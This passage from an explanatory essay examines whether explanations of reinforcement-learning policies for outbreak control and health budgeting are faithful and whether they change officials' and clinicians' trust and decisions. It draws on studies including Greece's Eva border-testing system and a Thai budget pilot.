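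The RL policy scored better than the simple rules in the comparison, including rules like those used during the pandemic. According to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Outperforms Traditional Methods in Controlling Disease Spread Between Prisons and Communities*, it reduced infections almost as much as controlling every place at once, with far less testing and much milder restrictions.

The team then analysed how the policy achieved this. It prioritised different characteristics in prisons than in communities. As the disease spread, it concentrated testing in places that were under threat but had no outbreak yet. According to the researchers, this helps because early detection leaves more time for other measures. An official could repeat that explanation in public and a prison doctor could dispute it, but neither could do so with a list of the network's weights.

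The policy's behaviour in the simulator shows the pattern, but the reason for it is an interpretation, since training rewarded the policy for its results and recorded no purpose. Places under threat might also be larger or better connected, and the network could be responding to those features instead. A direct check would be to vary the threat to a place in the simulator, while holding its size and connections fixed, to see whether the allocation of testing changes.

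A pattern across the state is also not enough to explain a particular decision. If a prison director asks why the prison has received no tests this week, the answer "the policy tests places before outbreaks begin" could mean that the prison is safe, that it is too late for early detection there, or that this week is an exception.

### A paragraph written by a language model

A large language model can turn any of this into fluent text, but it needs accurate input. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a decision tree to copy the policy, take the path through the tree that applies to the case, and give that path to a language model with instructions to explain the action. They use the tree only for the explanation, and the original policy still makes the decisions.

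Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated search-and-rescue teams that followed known strategies, so an expert could check each explanation against the truth. In one set of situations, the visible facts fitted two strategies equally well. For agents that put exploration first, explanations based on a tree path identified the right strategy in 90 percent of these cases, while those based on examples of the agent's past behaviour identified it in none.

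The same explanations were much less accurate about the agent's goal. They identified the specific goal correctly in 35 percent of ambiguous cases and 25 percent of cases with a distant goal. Each figure is based on 20 samples, and the language model was GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. A better language model would probably make fewer mistakes about the path, but it could not correct a path that differs from what the policy does.

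A language model that puts a tree path into words could give the tracer a reason that isn't in the path. Suppose the path for a man is "no symptoms, two positive tests in the cluster, exposed fewer than five days ago, therefore test." The model might write that he should take a test because two colleagues are infected and the virus is often detectable before symptoms begin. The second reason is medically sensible, but the model added it, and nothing in the sentence shows that. Zhang and colleagues found that tree paths considerably reduced such inventions, but that laypeople had trouble noticing the ones that remained.

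### Does the explanation match the network?

Any of these explanations can be fluent but wrong, so researchers need a test that does not depend on how convincing they sound. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common test, in which researchers remove the inputs identified as critical and measure how much the policy's performance drops. A large drop supports the explanation. Removing the inputs identified as unimportant should make little difference.

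For a testing policy, they could blank out every contact's symptoms, run the simulator again and compare the scores. The problem of impossible people applies here too, since a network may do badly on blanked-out records only because its training data included none. The test also averages over many contacts, so it could show that symptoms affect the policy's decisions in general even if the explanation for one woman was wrong.

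Explanations based on a simpler copy of the policy are usually tested by measuring how often the copy and the original choose the same action, as in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026). Two policies can agree on every action and still rely on different inputs, as Gross and colleagues' simulated taxis did, so even perfect agreement would not prove that the copy and the network choose actions for the same reasons.

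In the SILVER study, 30 people with training in RL were also given a decision tree and asked what it would do in situations from Ms. Pac-Man. Success shows that people can read the tree, but it is not evidence about the network. The two must have differed, since the tree scored higher in the game than the policy it was meant to explain.

Written explanations can be tested more strictly. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) converts the text into rules, then measures how often the rules match the policy and how well they perform when used in its place. A vague explanation fails because it can't be converted into usable rules. The method does not yet cover explanations that compare two options, but a contact tracer with too few tests has to explain why one person gets a test and another doesn't.

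Fidelity can also fall when conditions change. *xSRL* (2024) reports that explanations of one simulated agent matched its actions only 42.8 percent of the time while the agent was under attack, partly because the agent had become less consistent. A new virus variant could also take a policy into situations that its explanations were never fitted to. An agency would then have to measure fidelity again, just when its staff most wanted explanations. These tests used games, robots and other standard tasks, so their percentages should not be applied to an outbreak policy.

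### An accurate explanation of a wrong simulator

Suppose an explanation passed every such test. It would still describe only what the network learned, and the network learned from a simulator.

Take the simulator's 1 percent daily chance of symptoms in an uninfected person. Suppose that an infected person has a 20 percent chance (an invented figure) and that the woman's infection probability before her cough was 11 percent. Her probability after the cough is then

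(0.11 × 0.20) / (0.11 × 0.20 + 0.89 × 0.01) = 0.71

A faithful explanation would show that the cough added 60 percentage points. Suppose it is a bad winter for colds, and 10 percent of uninfected people have symptoms on a given day. The correct probability is then about 20 percent, so the cough should have added only 9 points. A negative test would release her at 20 percent but not at 71 percent. The explanation is the same whether or not colds are common, and in the bad winter it gives the tracer a precise reason to keep a probably healthy woman at home.

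The pandemic studies have the same limit. Roy and colleagues supported their reading of the weights by pointing out that people in their simulator use the shops near their homes. This is good evidence that the network learned the simulator's rules, but they wrote those rules. In the Stanford study, how people move between places in the model determines which prisons count as under threat. If prison staff travelled differently in a later epidemic, the policy could test the wrong prisons early, even though the account of its strategy would still be correct.

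Researchers have to compare a simulator with records from real outbreaks to find out whether it is right. For example, they can count how many uninfected contacts report a cough each day. Explanations can help them decide what to count. An epidemiologist who reads that one cough added 60 points, in a winter when coughs are common, has a good reason to look up the 1 percent figure.

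## Do explanations change what officials trust and do?

The most direct measurement of whether explanations raise trust in an RL policy for public health comes from Thailand, where the policy divides a health budget rather than managing an outbreak. Songserm, Pitakaso and colleagues (2026), in *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built it for Health Region 10, a northeastern region of 4.6 million people. Each quarter, one network splits the money among nutrition, mental health, risky behaviour such as heavy drinking, and accident prevention, and four more networks turn those shares into programmes. The networks trained in a simulator with 460,000 artificial residents and produced 127 budget plans that trade off health gains, cost-effectiveness and equality between income groups.

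Twenty-eight provincial officials (12 medical directors and 16 programme managers) looked at three kinds of explanation: heatmaps of attention weights, SHAP charts of the facts behind an allocation, and counterfactual curves showing the effects of a larger or smaller allocation. Ninety-two percent of them rated the counterfactual explanations very useful. For example, the recommended plan gives nutrition 4.2 billion baht, and the counterfactuals show that cutting this to 3.0 billion would save 67,000 fewer years of healthy life, while raising it to 5.5 billion would save 12,000 more. An official could use those figures in a budget negotiation.

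The officials' average trust in the recommendations rose from 5.2 out of 10 before the explanations to 7.8 afterwards. They scored 8.3 out of 10 on a comprehension test the team designed, and 89 percent said they could explain the reasoning to district staff. Songserm and colleagues also report a trust rating of 4.4 for an ordinary RL network without explanations. That network saved 0.5 percent more years of healthy life in the simulator, which the team considered a small sacrifice for the extra trust.

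The rise in trust is large, but the design can't show what caused it. Songserm and colleagues report no control group, so trust might also have risen if the officials had spent the same time with the system without seeing explanations. The developers ran the study, and officials may have given higher ratings out of politeness after a demonstration.

The comparison with the unexplained network is even weaker. Songserm and colleagues do not say who gave that network its 4.4 rating, and its recommendations differed from those of the explained network. Expert agreement that its policies were appropriate was also lower, at 67 percent against 89 percent, so some of the distrust may have been justified.

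### The expert committee and the pilot

Human review may also have contributed to the trust. Candidate budget plans had to pass three checks during training. The first limited how far a policy could change in one update, the second required it to beat the existing budget under pessimistic assumptions, and the third was a review by a committee of 15 experts. Of 2,000 candidates, the first check rejected 18, the second 12 and the committee 17, for a total of 47. The rejected plans included coercive programmes to change behaviour, purchases that would have taken longer than the 18 months available, and services for rural clinics that lacked the equipment. The counts are not fully consistent, because a breakdown by type of fault assigns 27 rejections to the committee, not 17.

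Explaining the network would not have revealed most of these faults. A counterfactual curve can show how many years of healthy life a coercive programme saves in the simulator, but the simulator's score doesn't penalise coercion.

Nearly half of the people who later put the system into practice had at first resisted its recommendations. One of them described the resistance as "Resolved through expert oversight" and did not mention the charts.

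The pilot ran for 12 months in Yasothon, a province of 547,000 people, where officials adapted the quarterly plans to local conditions. A composite health score rose by 23.1 points there and by 2.4 points in neighbouring Roi Et, which kept its usual budget process. The difference is 20.7 points, although the abstract reports the full 23.1 as a percentage. Only one province was compared with one other, so other differences between them could have contributed, and Roi Et is not among the five provinces that Songserm and colleagues list for the region.

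Of 34 people who carried out the pilot, 91 percent wanted it to continue. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same percentage alongside a figure of 127 interviews, which also included community representatives. The 34 implementers include 12 medical directors and 16 programme managers, the same numbers as in the trust study, so the officials who rated their trust were probably running the pilot and had a stake in its success. Because the pilot had no group that worked without explanations, it can't show whether the explanations improved any decision.

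### Right and wrong advice

Even if the explanations caused the rise from 5.2 to 7.8, this would be an improvement only if officials came to trust good plans more than bad ones. Songserm and colleagues could have tested this by mixing some of the 47 rejected plans with approved ones, showing the officials the same kinds of chart for each, and asking which plans to adopt. If trust had risen equally for both, the explanations would have persuaded officials without helping them tell good plans from bad ones.

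Lee and See's misuse and disuse correspond here to accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) and rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) show how to count both in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to judge 21 short patient cases each. Every case came with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong in 11 of the cases.

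| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 568 | 112 (under-reliance) | 680 |
| Wrong advice | 374 (over-reliance) | 374 | 748 |

The clinicians accepted half of the wrong advice and rejected about one in six correct recommendations. The rejections include 50 cases in which a clinician recorded no decision, most of them probably because a 45-second limit ran out. Yet the clinicians' trust ratings averaged about 0.8 points lower for wrong advice than for correct advice on a seven-point scale. A questionnaire alone would have made them look better at spotting errors than their decisions did. The experiment offers a method for studying explanations, but it had no group that received them, so it provides no evidence on whether they work.

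The table also shows why a single acceptance rate is not enough to judge an explanation. Suppose an explanation made these clinicians accept ten percentage points more of both the right and the wrong advice. They would make slightly fewer good decisions, because more than half of the advice was wrong. With a system that is right nine times in ten, the same change would raise the share of good decisions by eight points, although the clinicians would be no better at telling good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes a similar point that people who accept everything from an accurate system perform well but are merely complying. The review found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective data. Attempts to improve it, for example with explanations, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty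 of the 22 studies recruited novices, who may respond differently from health workers.

Following a system's advice becomes dangerous when a system that is usually right makes a mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. A tracer whose list has looked sensible for a week could be similarly inclined to accept a mistake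 in it.

### Doctors with advice from an RL policy

An older experiment comes closest to the tracer's situation, because its advice came from a policy trained by RL and professionals received it both with and without an explanation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, presented 86 intensive-care doctors with records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each:

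- the patient's data alone
- the data and the doses that other doctors had given similar patients
- the data and the policy's recommended doses
- the data, the recommended doses and an explanation

The recommendation without an explanation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from the doses doctors chose using the data alone. With an explanation, the average shift was 85 ml an hour. For the blood-pressure drug, the two shifts were equal to two decimal places. The policy's advice therefore influenced the doctors, but adding an explanation had no measurable effect.

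The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5. Those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice any more closely, so the 92 percent of Thai officials who found the counterfactual explanations very useful may not be more likely to act on the advice.

The explanation in this experiment was limited, though. The policy sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. Doctors saw the five facts that made a patient most typical of the group, but not why that group should receive those doses. Some said the facts did not seem physiologically plausible. Such cases also have no agreed correct dose, so Nagendran and colleagues could measure whether the advice changed doctors' decisions but not whether it improved them.

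*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of physicians' decisions, using ratings that five experts had given every possible treatment in advance. The researchers gave 228 critical-care physicians in the United States four to six difficult cases each. The advice came from a model that compares death rates among similar past patients, not from RL. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice and withheld it for one case. The table shows how often physicians chose a treatment with the experts' top rating, and how often they would have done so by always following the advice.

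| Advice shown | Physicians' choices | Always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommended treatment did far better than the recommendation itself. When it was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, for example by keeping the recommended amount of fluid and changing the drug. Several wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. They also did better than physicians without advice, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077), and better than physicians who saw options to avoid, a difference that is probably not due to chance. They showed some over-reliance, choosing the exact recommended treatment more often than unaided physicians did, whether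 it was good or poor.

Showing physicians several options did not help, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". In Thailand, however, 97 percent of the people who carried out the pilot considered the menu of trade-offs important to its success. Time may explain the difference, since a budget committee has weeks to compare plans, while the physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case. A contact tracer on the phone has about as little time as the physicians, so a display that suits a committee could burden tracers.

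### Where explanations seemed to help

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from a study of radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists in the United States to four groups and asked each person to diagnose 20 patients. One group worked alone. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, an older language model, as a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone and by 7.2 points over the plain answer. The list did not clearly improve accuracy over working alone.

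Some of that gain probably came from better answers rather than better understanding. Asking a language model to reason in steps can change its conclusion, and the step-by-step diagnoses were right in 80 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for the plain answers. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, although it still did better in another analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. A post-hoc explanation of an outbreak policy could not improve the answers, because it does not change the network's ranking.

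It is also unclear whether the reasoning helped radiologists catch mistakes, as Spitzer and colleagues suggest it did. Radiologists who saw it followed a wrong diagnosis about 30 percent of the time. With a plain answer, the rate was 25 to 31 percent, depending on whether the brief text that came with it was also wrong. Radiologists shown the list did much worse, following a wrong first choice in 63 to 80 percent of cases.

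Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured both trust and behaviour when ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. The clinicians worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation based on similar images from the model's training. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second drop was small enough to be chance. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, which could also be chance. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

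Individual clinicians also reacted in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. One agreed with the model on 49 percent of images before seeing explanations and on 98 percent afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97 percent to 69 percent. Neither experience nor attitudes to AI predicted who would benefit. If tracers vary as much, an explanation that has no effect on average could still make some of them worse at the job.

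Reviews of the wider medical literature also report mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians who were given explanations were better at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians accept more wrong advice.

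*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations by language models led people to rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. Persuasive explanations also made response times longer and more variable, which is a problem for a tracer with dozens of names to get through. An agency therefore has no good reason to assume that adding explanations to a ranked list will either improve or worsen its tracers' decisions.

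### An experiment with contact tracers

None of these experiments involved contact tracers or a ranking of people for scarce tests. A proper experiment would randomly assign working tracers to four groups. The first would see only contact records, the second would also see the ranked list, and the third would get the list with a faithful explanation. The fourth would get the list with an explanation that reads just as well but is unrelated to the network's decision. Nagendran and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which good and poor explanations changed people's answers by similar amounts. If that happened with tracers, the third and fourth groups would behave alike, and the agency would know that its explanations worked mainly by reassuring people.

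The researchers would also have to define wrong advice without relying on test results. Most contacts with a 15 percent infection probability will test negative, but testing them may still have been the right decision. The researchers would do better to plant two kinds of known error. In the first, the tracer learns something on the phone that was missing from the network's data, for example that a contact was abroad on the day of the supposed exposure. This tests whether tracers act on their own knowledge when the list contradicts it. In the second, the simulator is wrong, for example because it gives too much weight to a cough when colds are unusually common. This tests whether an explanation can lead tracers to question the network.

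Actors could play contacts to make the phone calls realistic. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* used a similar simulation, in which physicians examined a mannequin while an experimenter played the bedside nurse. Some of the AI recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

The researchers would record how much correct and how much wrong advice each tracer accepted, and how long each decision took. Tracers should be able to move a contact a few places down the list or advise quarantine without a test, because a simple choice between accepting and rejecting would miss the partial changes that Sivaraman and colleagues observed. The simulator, with its errors corrected, could then score the final decisions by infectious days outside quarantine, needless quarantine days and tests used. Tracers should rate their trust in a separate questionnaire before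 they learn which advice was wrong.

A second version could show the information in stages, as in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which separates the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation within one decision. Tracers would use the records to choose whom to test, then choose again after seeing the list and a third time after reading the explanation. Because the first choice would be recorded, researchers could also use Nicolson and colleagues' proposed definition of appropriate reliance, under which people should follow advice when it is better than their own estimate, even if it is imperfect. But people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, so this version could not replace the separate groups.

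Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because people who see many mistakes become suspicious. The experiment therefore needs many participants. Suppose tracers accept 50 percent of wrong recommendations, and an explanation lowers this to 40 percent. Researchers would need about 385 wrong recommendations in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 11 errors per person, as in the experiment with nurses, that works out to 35 tracers per group. If each tracer handles 40 recommendations and only two are wrong, a group needs about 190 tracers. The true number would be higher, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. Few local health departments employ that many tracers, so several would have to run the experiment together.

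## Has opacity kept health agencies from using these policies?

Technical papers often give opacity as a reason why a system goes unused. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, for example, states in its introduction that without enough transparency, people may see AI outputs as black boxes, "which limits trust and hinders clinical adoption". Peng and Perrault more cautiously write that opacity may limit both. Trust and adoption need different evidence, though. A questionnaire can measure trust, but to show that opacity prevented adoption, researchers would need to find at least one agency that considered a policy and turned it down because nobody could explain it.

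### The sources behind the claim

Peng and Perrault don't describe a health agency that opacity has kept from using these policies, and the works they cite probably don't either. The first version of their paper, from March 2026, cites two articles for its sentence about trust and adoption, a 2020 article on RL and COVID-19 by Alamo and three co-authors and a 2021 article on optimal control of COVID-19 by Shiqing Hu and others. Searches for the two titles find neither article, so the references may contain mistakes. The closest match to the first is *Data-Driven Methods for Present and Future Pandemics* (Alamo, Reina and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods for monitoring, modelling and managing a pandemic. A survey of methods is unlikely to include measurements of officials' trust, and a paper on optimal control is even less likely to.

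Work on explainability in medicine supports the claim better, but the argument is ethical. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) assess what explainability contributes to medical AI and evaluate it ethically. They observe that the lack of explainability still draws criticism even though AI has outperformed people at some analytical tasks, and they treat it as a medical, legal and social question as well as a technical one. An ethical evaluation can give an agency good reasons to insist on explanations, but finding out whether agencies have refused systems for lack of them would require studying what agencies did.

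### Policies that stayed in the simulator

Reviews of the field are a natural place to look for cases where health agencies refused to use these policies. Bolshov and Chumachenko searched four databases in December 2025 and found 512 records. Ten met their criteria, and they added three from reference lists. All 13 studies tested their policies in simulation. Bolshov and Chumachenko report that one study compared its policy only with two other learning algorithms, and another only with random or untrained policies. Their conclusion that RL beat simple rules and real government strategies in all 13 studies is therefore a little too strong.

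They also write that adoption in public health depends on transparent reasoning, and call interpretability a "critical methodological gap", but they cite no agency's decision as evidence. They take a broad view of what helps, including studies that described patterns in a policy's behaviour, such as a long first lockdown followed by short ones, and studies that built in readable thresholds. They also include realistic simulators, which can give an official a reason to believe a policy's results but don't explain its decisions. They even count explicit Q-values as an aid to interpretability, although a Q-value is a forecast with no explanation.

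At the end of the review, Bolshov and Chumachenko list seven steps for moving RL from simulation into practice. These include common benchmarks, better models of the economy and of behaviour, and methods that account for uncertainty. The last step is to use RL-based tools with epidemiologists and health agencies during live outbreaks, and to see how well the tools work when data arrive late and behaviour changes. Interpretability is not one of the seven, although elsewhere in the review they want such tools to be transparent.

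The survey by Liu and colleagues began with 49 publications from the medical database PubMed and kept 19. It proposes three directions for future research: learning combinations of many measures, coordinating neighbouring regions, and building common benchmarks. It doesn't list interpretability. Only one of the 19 papers dealt with coordination between regions, which Liu and colleagues say is partly because regions have incompatible data systems, conflicting interests and private information that they can't easily share.

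Neither review describes an agency that was offered a policy and refused it. This is weak evidence that refusals are rare, because researchers seldom publish papers about failed negotiations. A simpler possible explanation is that nobody offered most of these policies to an agency.

Liu and colleagues describe one system in the 19 papers as deployed, the Greek border-testing system Eva. Bolshov and Chumachenko's review does not include Eva because they excluded studies of testing.

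### How Eva chose whom to test

In the summer of 2020, Greece wanted tourists back but could not test them all. Its scientific committee had not approved rapid tests, and new machines for laboratory PCR tests would have taken three to six months to obtain and set up. Other European countries set entry rules by where travellers came from. Travellers from white-listed countries could enter freely, those from grey-listed countries had to show a negative PCR test, those from red-listed countries had to quarantine, and those from black-listed countries could enter only for an essential reason. Governments assigned countries to these lists mainly using published figures on cases, deaths and positive tests.

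Greece first planned to test arrivals at random but instead used Eva at all 40 of its airports, seaports and land crossings from 6 August to 1 November. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes the system and its results. (Hamsa Bastani, the first author, is not the Bastani who developed VIPER.) In August and September, Eva processed forms from about 41,800 households a day and tested about 17 percent of the households that arrived.

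Each day followed the same steps:

1. At least 24 hours before arrival, every household filled in a form with its country and region of origin, age groups, genders, and date and point of entry.
2. Eva sorted travellers into types. Once a week, it used LASSO regression, a statistical method that discards inputs that add little to a prediction, to find regions whose travellers were riskier than others from the same country.
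3. It estimated the share of infected travellers in each type, using the past 14 days of test results.
4. It divided the day's tests at each point of entry among the types.
5. Laboratories returned results within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva used them to update its estimates.

Step 3 is difficult because only about two travellers in 1,000 were infected, and some countries sent few people. One positive result could make such a country look dangerous. Eva therefore used empirical Bayes, a method that moves each type's estimate towards the average of all types, and moves it most when the type has few tests. As an invented example, suppose the average counts as much as 1,000 earlier tests with two positives. A type with one positive in 100 tests then gets an estimate of 3/1,100, or 0.27 percent. A type with 50 positives in 5,000 tests has the same raw rate of 1 percent, but its estimate is 52/6,000,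 or 0.87 percent, because it has many more tests.

Step 4 makes Eva an RL system. It addresses a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a system must choose between the option that has done best so far and options it has hardly tried. If Eva had tested only the types with the highest estimates, it would soon have had no recent results for the others and could have missed a sudden rise in infections. Eva therefore gave each type a score, called an optimistic Gittins index, that combined the estimated risk with the uncertainty about it. A type with an estimate of 0.3 percent and a plausible range of 0.05 to 1 percent could score higher than one with an estimate of 0.4 percent and a range of 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

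Many tests were still at the laboratory each morning. Eva reduced its uncertainty about a type as if its pending tests had already come back with the expected results. Otherwise, it might have used another day's tests to find out what the laboratory was about to report.

### What targeted testing achieved

Nobody tested travellers at random that summer, so the designers had to estimate what random testing would have found. They knew how likely Eva was to test each type of traveller, so they could reweight the cases it found. If travellers of one type had an 80 percent chance of being tested under Eva and a 20 percent chance under random testing, each case of that type counts as a quarter of a case. Bastani and colleagues applied this method to random testing and to three policies based on published figures. The table gives the estimated number of cases each would have found, as a percentage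 of the number Eva found.

| Basis for choosing travellers | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 54 | 73 |
| Cases per head in the country of origin | 69 | 92 |
| Deaths per head | 73 | 89 |
| Share of tests that were positive | 80 | 87 |

The margins of error are about 9 to 12 percentage points, so Eva's lead over the last three policies in October is uncertain. Fewer tourists arrived that month, and the share of travellers tested rose from about 18 to 31 percent. How a country chooses whom to test matters less when it can test a larger share of travellers.

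These are the designers' own estimates, but they come from real travellers with real test results, not from a simulator.

### What the designers kept readable

Eva could rank a less likely case above a more likely one, as Peng and Perrault's ranking can. Bastani and colleagues recognised that tests used to learn about an uncertain type may seem wasteful, and they had to explain the reason for these tests to officials. They write that they chose their methods partly to make this explanation easy.

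Empirical Bayes gives each type an estimate and a range, so an official can see that a type with a wide range may be much riskier than its estimate suggests. The Gittins index combines the estimate and range into one number for each type, and the same data always produce the same number. The designers rejected two common alternatives. Thompson sampling draws a random plausible risk for each type and favours the types with the highest draws, so chance might be part of the reason a country received more tests than it did the day before. The other method represents uncertainty as an ellipsoid in many dimensions, which cannot be drawn on a chart.

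Choosing the readable method did not worsen performance, at least for estimating risk. In a companion paper, *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues), the designers report that their estimates were far more accurate than those of a comparably simple method and much more stable than those of gradient boosting, a black-box method that combines many decision trees.

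Officials saw two main charts on their dashboards. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta reproduce them in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health* with the names of the traveller types removed. The first ranks every type by estimated risk on a given day, with the range around each estimate. The second shows how many arrivals of each type would and would not be tested. An official could see at a glance that almost everybody in the riskiest types got a test and that every other type got a few. The designers also combined the risk estimates with travellers' destinations to make maps of Greece, which helped officials decide where to send mobile testing units.

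Explaining one traveller's selection was fairly easy too. Eva used only a person's type, which that summer depended only on country and region, even though the form also asked for age and gender. The explanation was therefore that recent travellers from the same place had tested positive unusually often, or that Greece had too few recent results from there. Explaining a decision about the woman with the cough in Peng and Perrault's system would take much longer.

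### What officials decided themselves

Officials set the number of tests for each point of entry, and Eva alone allocated them. Airport nurses had no ranked list to reconsider, because the system assigned all the day's tests at midnight and sent travellers their codes within minutes. Eva's charts were for ministries and expert committees. Its history therefore provides little evidence of how a contact tracer would treat a neural network's advice.

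Grey-listing a country reduced travel from it by about 39 percent, because travellers then needed PCR tests, which were expensive and hard to get. It could also cause diplomatic trouble. Eva identified candidates for the grey list, usually when it estimated that more than 0.5 percent of travellers from a country were infected. The national COVID-19 taskforce discussed these candidates, and the prime minister's office had to approve any grey-listing. Ten countries went on the grey list that summer. Bastani and colleagues estimate that grey-listing countries early kept out additional infected travellers, equal in number to 6.7 percent of those caught at the border using Eva.

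In theory, the designers could have calculated the best cut-off for grey-listing if officials had stated how many tourists they would give up to prevent one infected arrival. The designers found such preferences hard to obtain, and officials preferred to keep some flexibility to consider other factors. A fixed cut-off would have been the most readable rule, so these officials valued flexibility over readability in a decision with political consequences.

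Training a cluster policy requires the same kind of number, the penalty α2 for a needless day of quarantine. A health agency might refuse to write that number down even if it understood everything else about the policy.

### Did readability lead to adoption?

Bastani and colleagues write that transparency "fostered trust across ministries" that used Eva's estimates for contact tracing, mobile testing and social distancing. They were well placed to see this because they met the government's COVID-19 committee twice a week. But they give no measurement of trust, and they were not neutral observers. Five of the nine authors belonged to the national taskforce, and a sixth was an unpaid adviser to the government.

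Those connections are also a rival explanation for why Greece adopted Eva. A health minister may trust a system because people the minister already trusts built it. The government was also under pressure to reopen because European tourism faced enormous losses, and its alternative to Eva was random testing.

Another explanation is that officials could check Eva's predictions. If it estimated that one type of traveller was risky, everyone could see within two days whether more of those travellers tested positive. A tracer can't check a marginal test value this way. The ministries might also have trusted an opaque system if its predictions kept coming true, and they would probably have stopped trusting a readable one if its predictions failed.

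Separating these explanations would have required offering a similar government an equally accurate but opaque version of Eva. No government received such an offer, and Greek officials never had to choose between a readable system and a better but opaque one. Eva also contained no neural network, so its success can't show whether officials would accept one.

Two other programmes, though neither involves an outbreak policy, suggest that a health organisation can use a learned policy that is not readable if there is enough support around it. The Thai officials piloted their neural budget policies for a year, with explanations and an expert committee to support them. In India, a maternal-health programme uses a related method to decide whom its staff should call.

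### Doubts about the simulator

The evidence that a neural outbreak policy works would come from a simulator, and a health agency might have good reasons not to accept it. In the studies that Bolshov and Chumachenko reviewed, the simulators are sometimes only loosely based on the places they represent. One team designed lockdowns for California, Arizona, Nevada and Utah in a simulator whose rates of spread came from Swedish data. Another simulated Shenzhen with contact patterns from Shanghai. A third used an artificial network of contacts and did not fit it to any real outbreak.

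Very good results can also raise doubts. In a simulation of King County, which includes Seattle, one policy ended an epidemic in 41 days with only six days of lockdown, compared with 118 to 141 days for the epidemic under the other policies. A county health officer might reasonably wonder whether real residents would follow the rules as well as the simulated ones did. Most of the reviewed studies treat compliance as fixed or as a penalty in the reward, and few let it fall as people grow tired of restrictions.

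Even an accurate explanation of the network would not remove that doubt, but a live trial could, which is why Bolshov and Chumachenko's last step is so important. Opacity still makes the problem worse, because epidemiologists can't search a network for questionable assumptions as easily as they can search a small decision tree, so the agency has little to rely on except the simulated score.

Eva largely avoided this barrier because it learned from tests on actual travellers. This was possible because Greece was going to test some travellers anyway, and a poor choice on the first day meant only some missed cases. An agency could introduce a cluster policy in a similar way, by running it in the background while tracers made the decisions and then comparing the two lists. The agency would learn how often the lists differed and how many infections each would have found among the people tested,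 but not whether untested contacts were infected.

### Late, missing and misleading data

A policy that is easy to understand can still be useless if its data are poor. The Eva team tested whether published figures could identify countries where more than 0.5 percent of travellers were infected. A machine-learning model given two weeks of figures on cases, deaths, tests and positive results had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.52, where 0.50 means guessing. Adding the country as an input raised the AUC to 0.62, which is still poor. Published case numbers typically lagged nine days behind infections among travellers. Most European governments were basing their border rules on figures like these, and a minister could easily have understood such a rule without learning that it hardly worked.

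Greece collected the data it needed by requiring every traveller to submit a form and storing every test result in one database. Contact-tracing teams have no such form. Peng and Perrault's scoring network needs each contact's symptoms and test results for the past three days, which the simulator supplies. With 20 clusters of 21 people, a team might have to call 420 people a day to ask about symptoms. At three minutes each, those calls would take 21 hours of staff time a day, not counting the work of acting on the network's scores.

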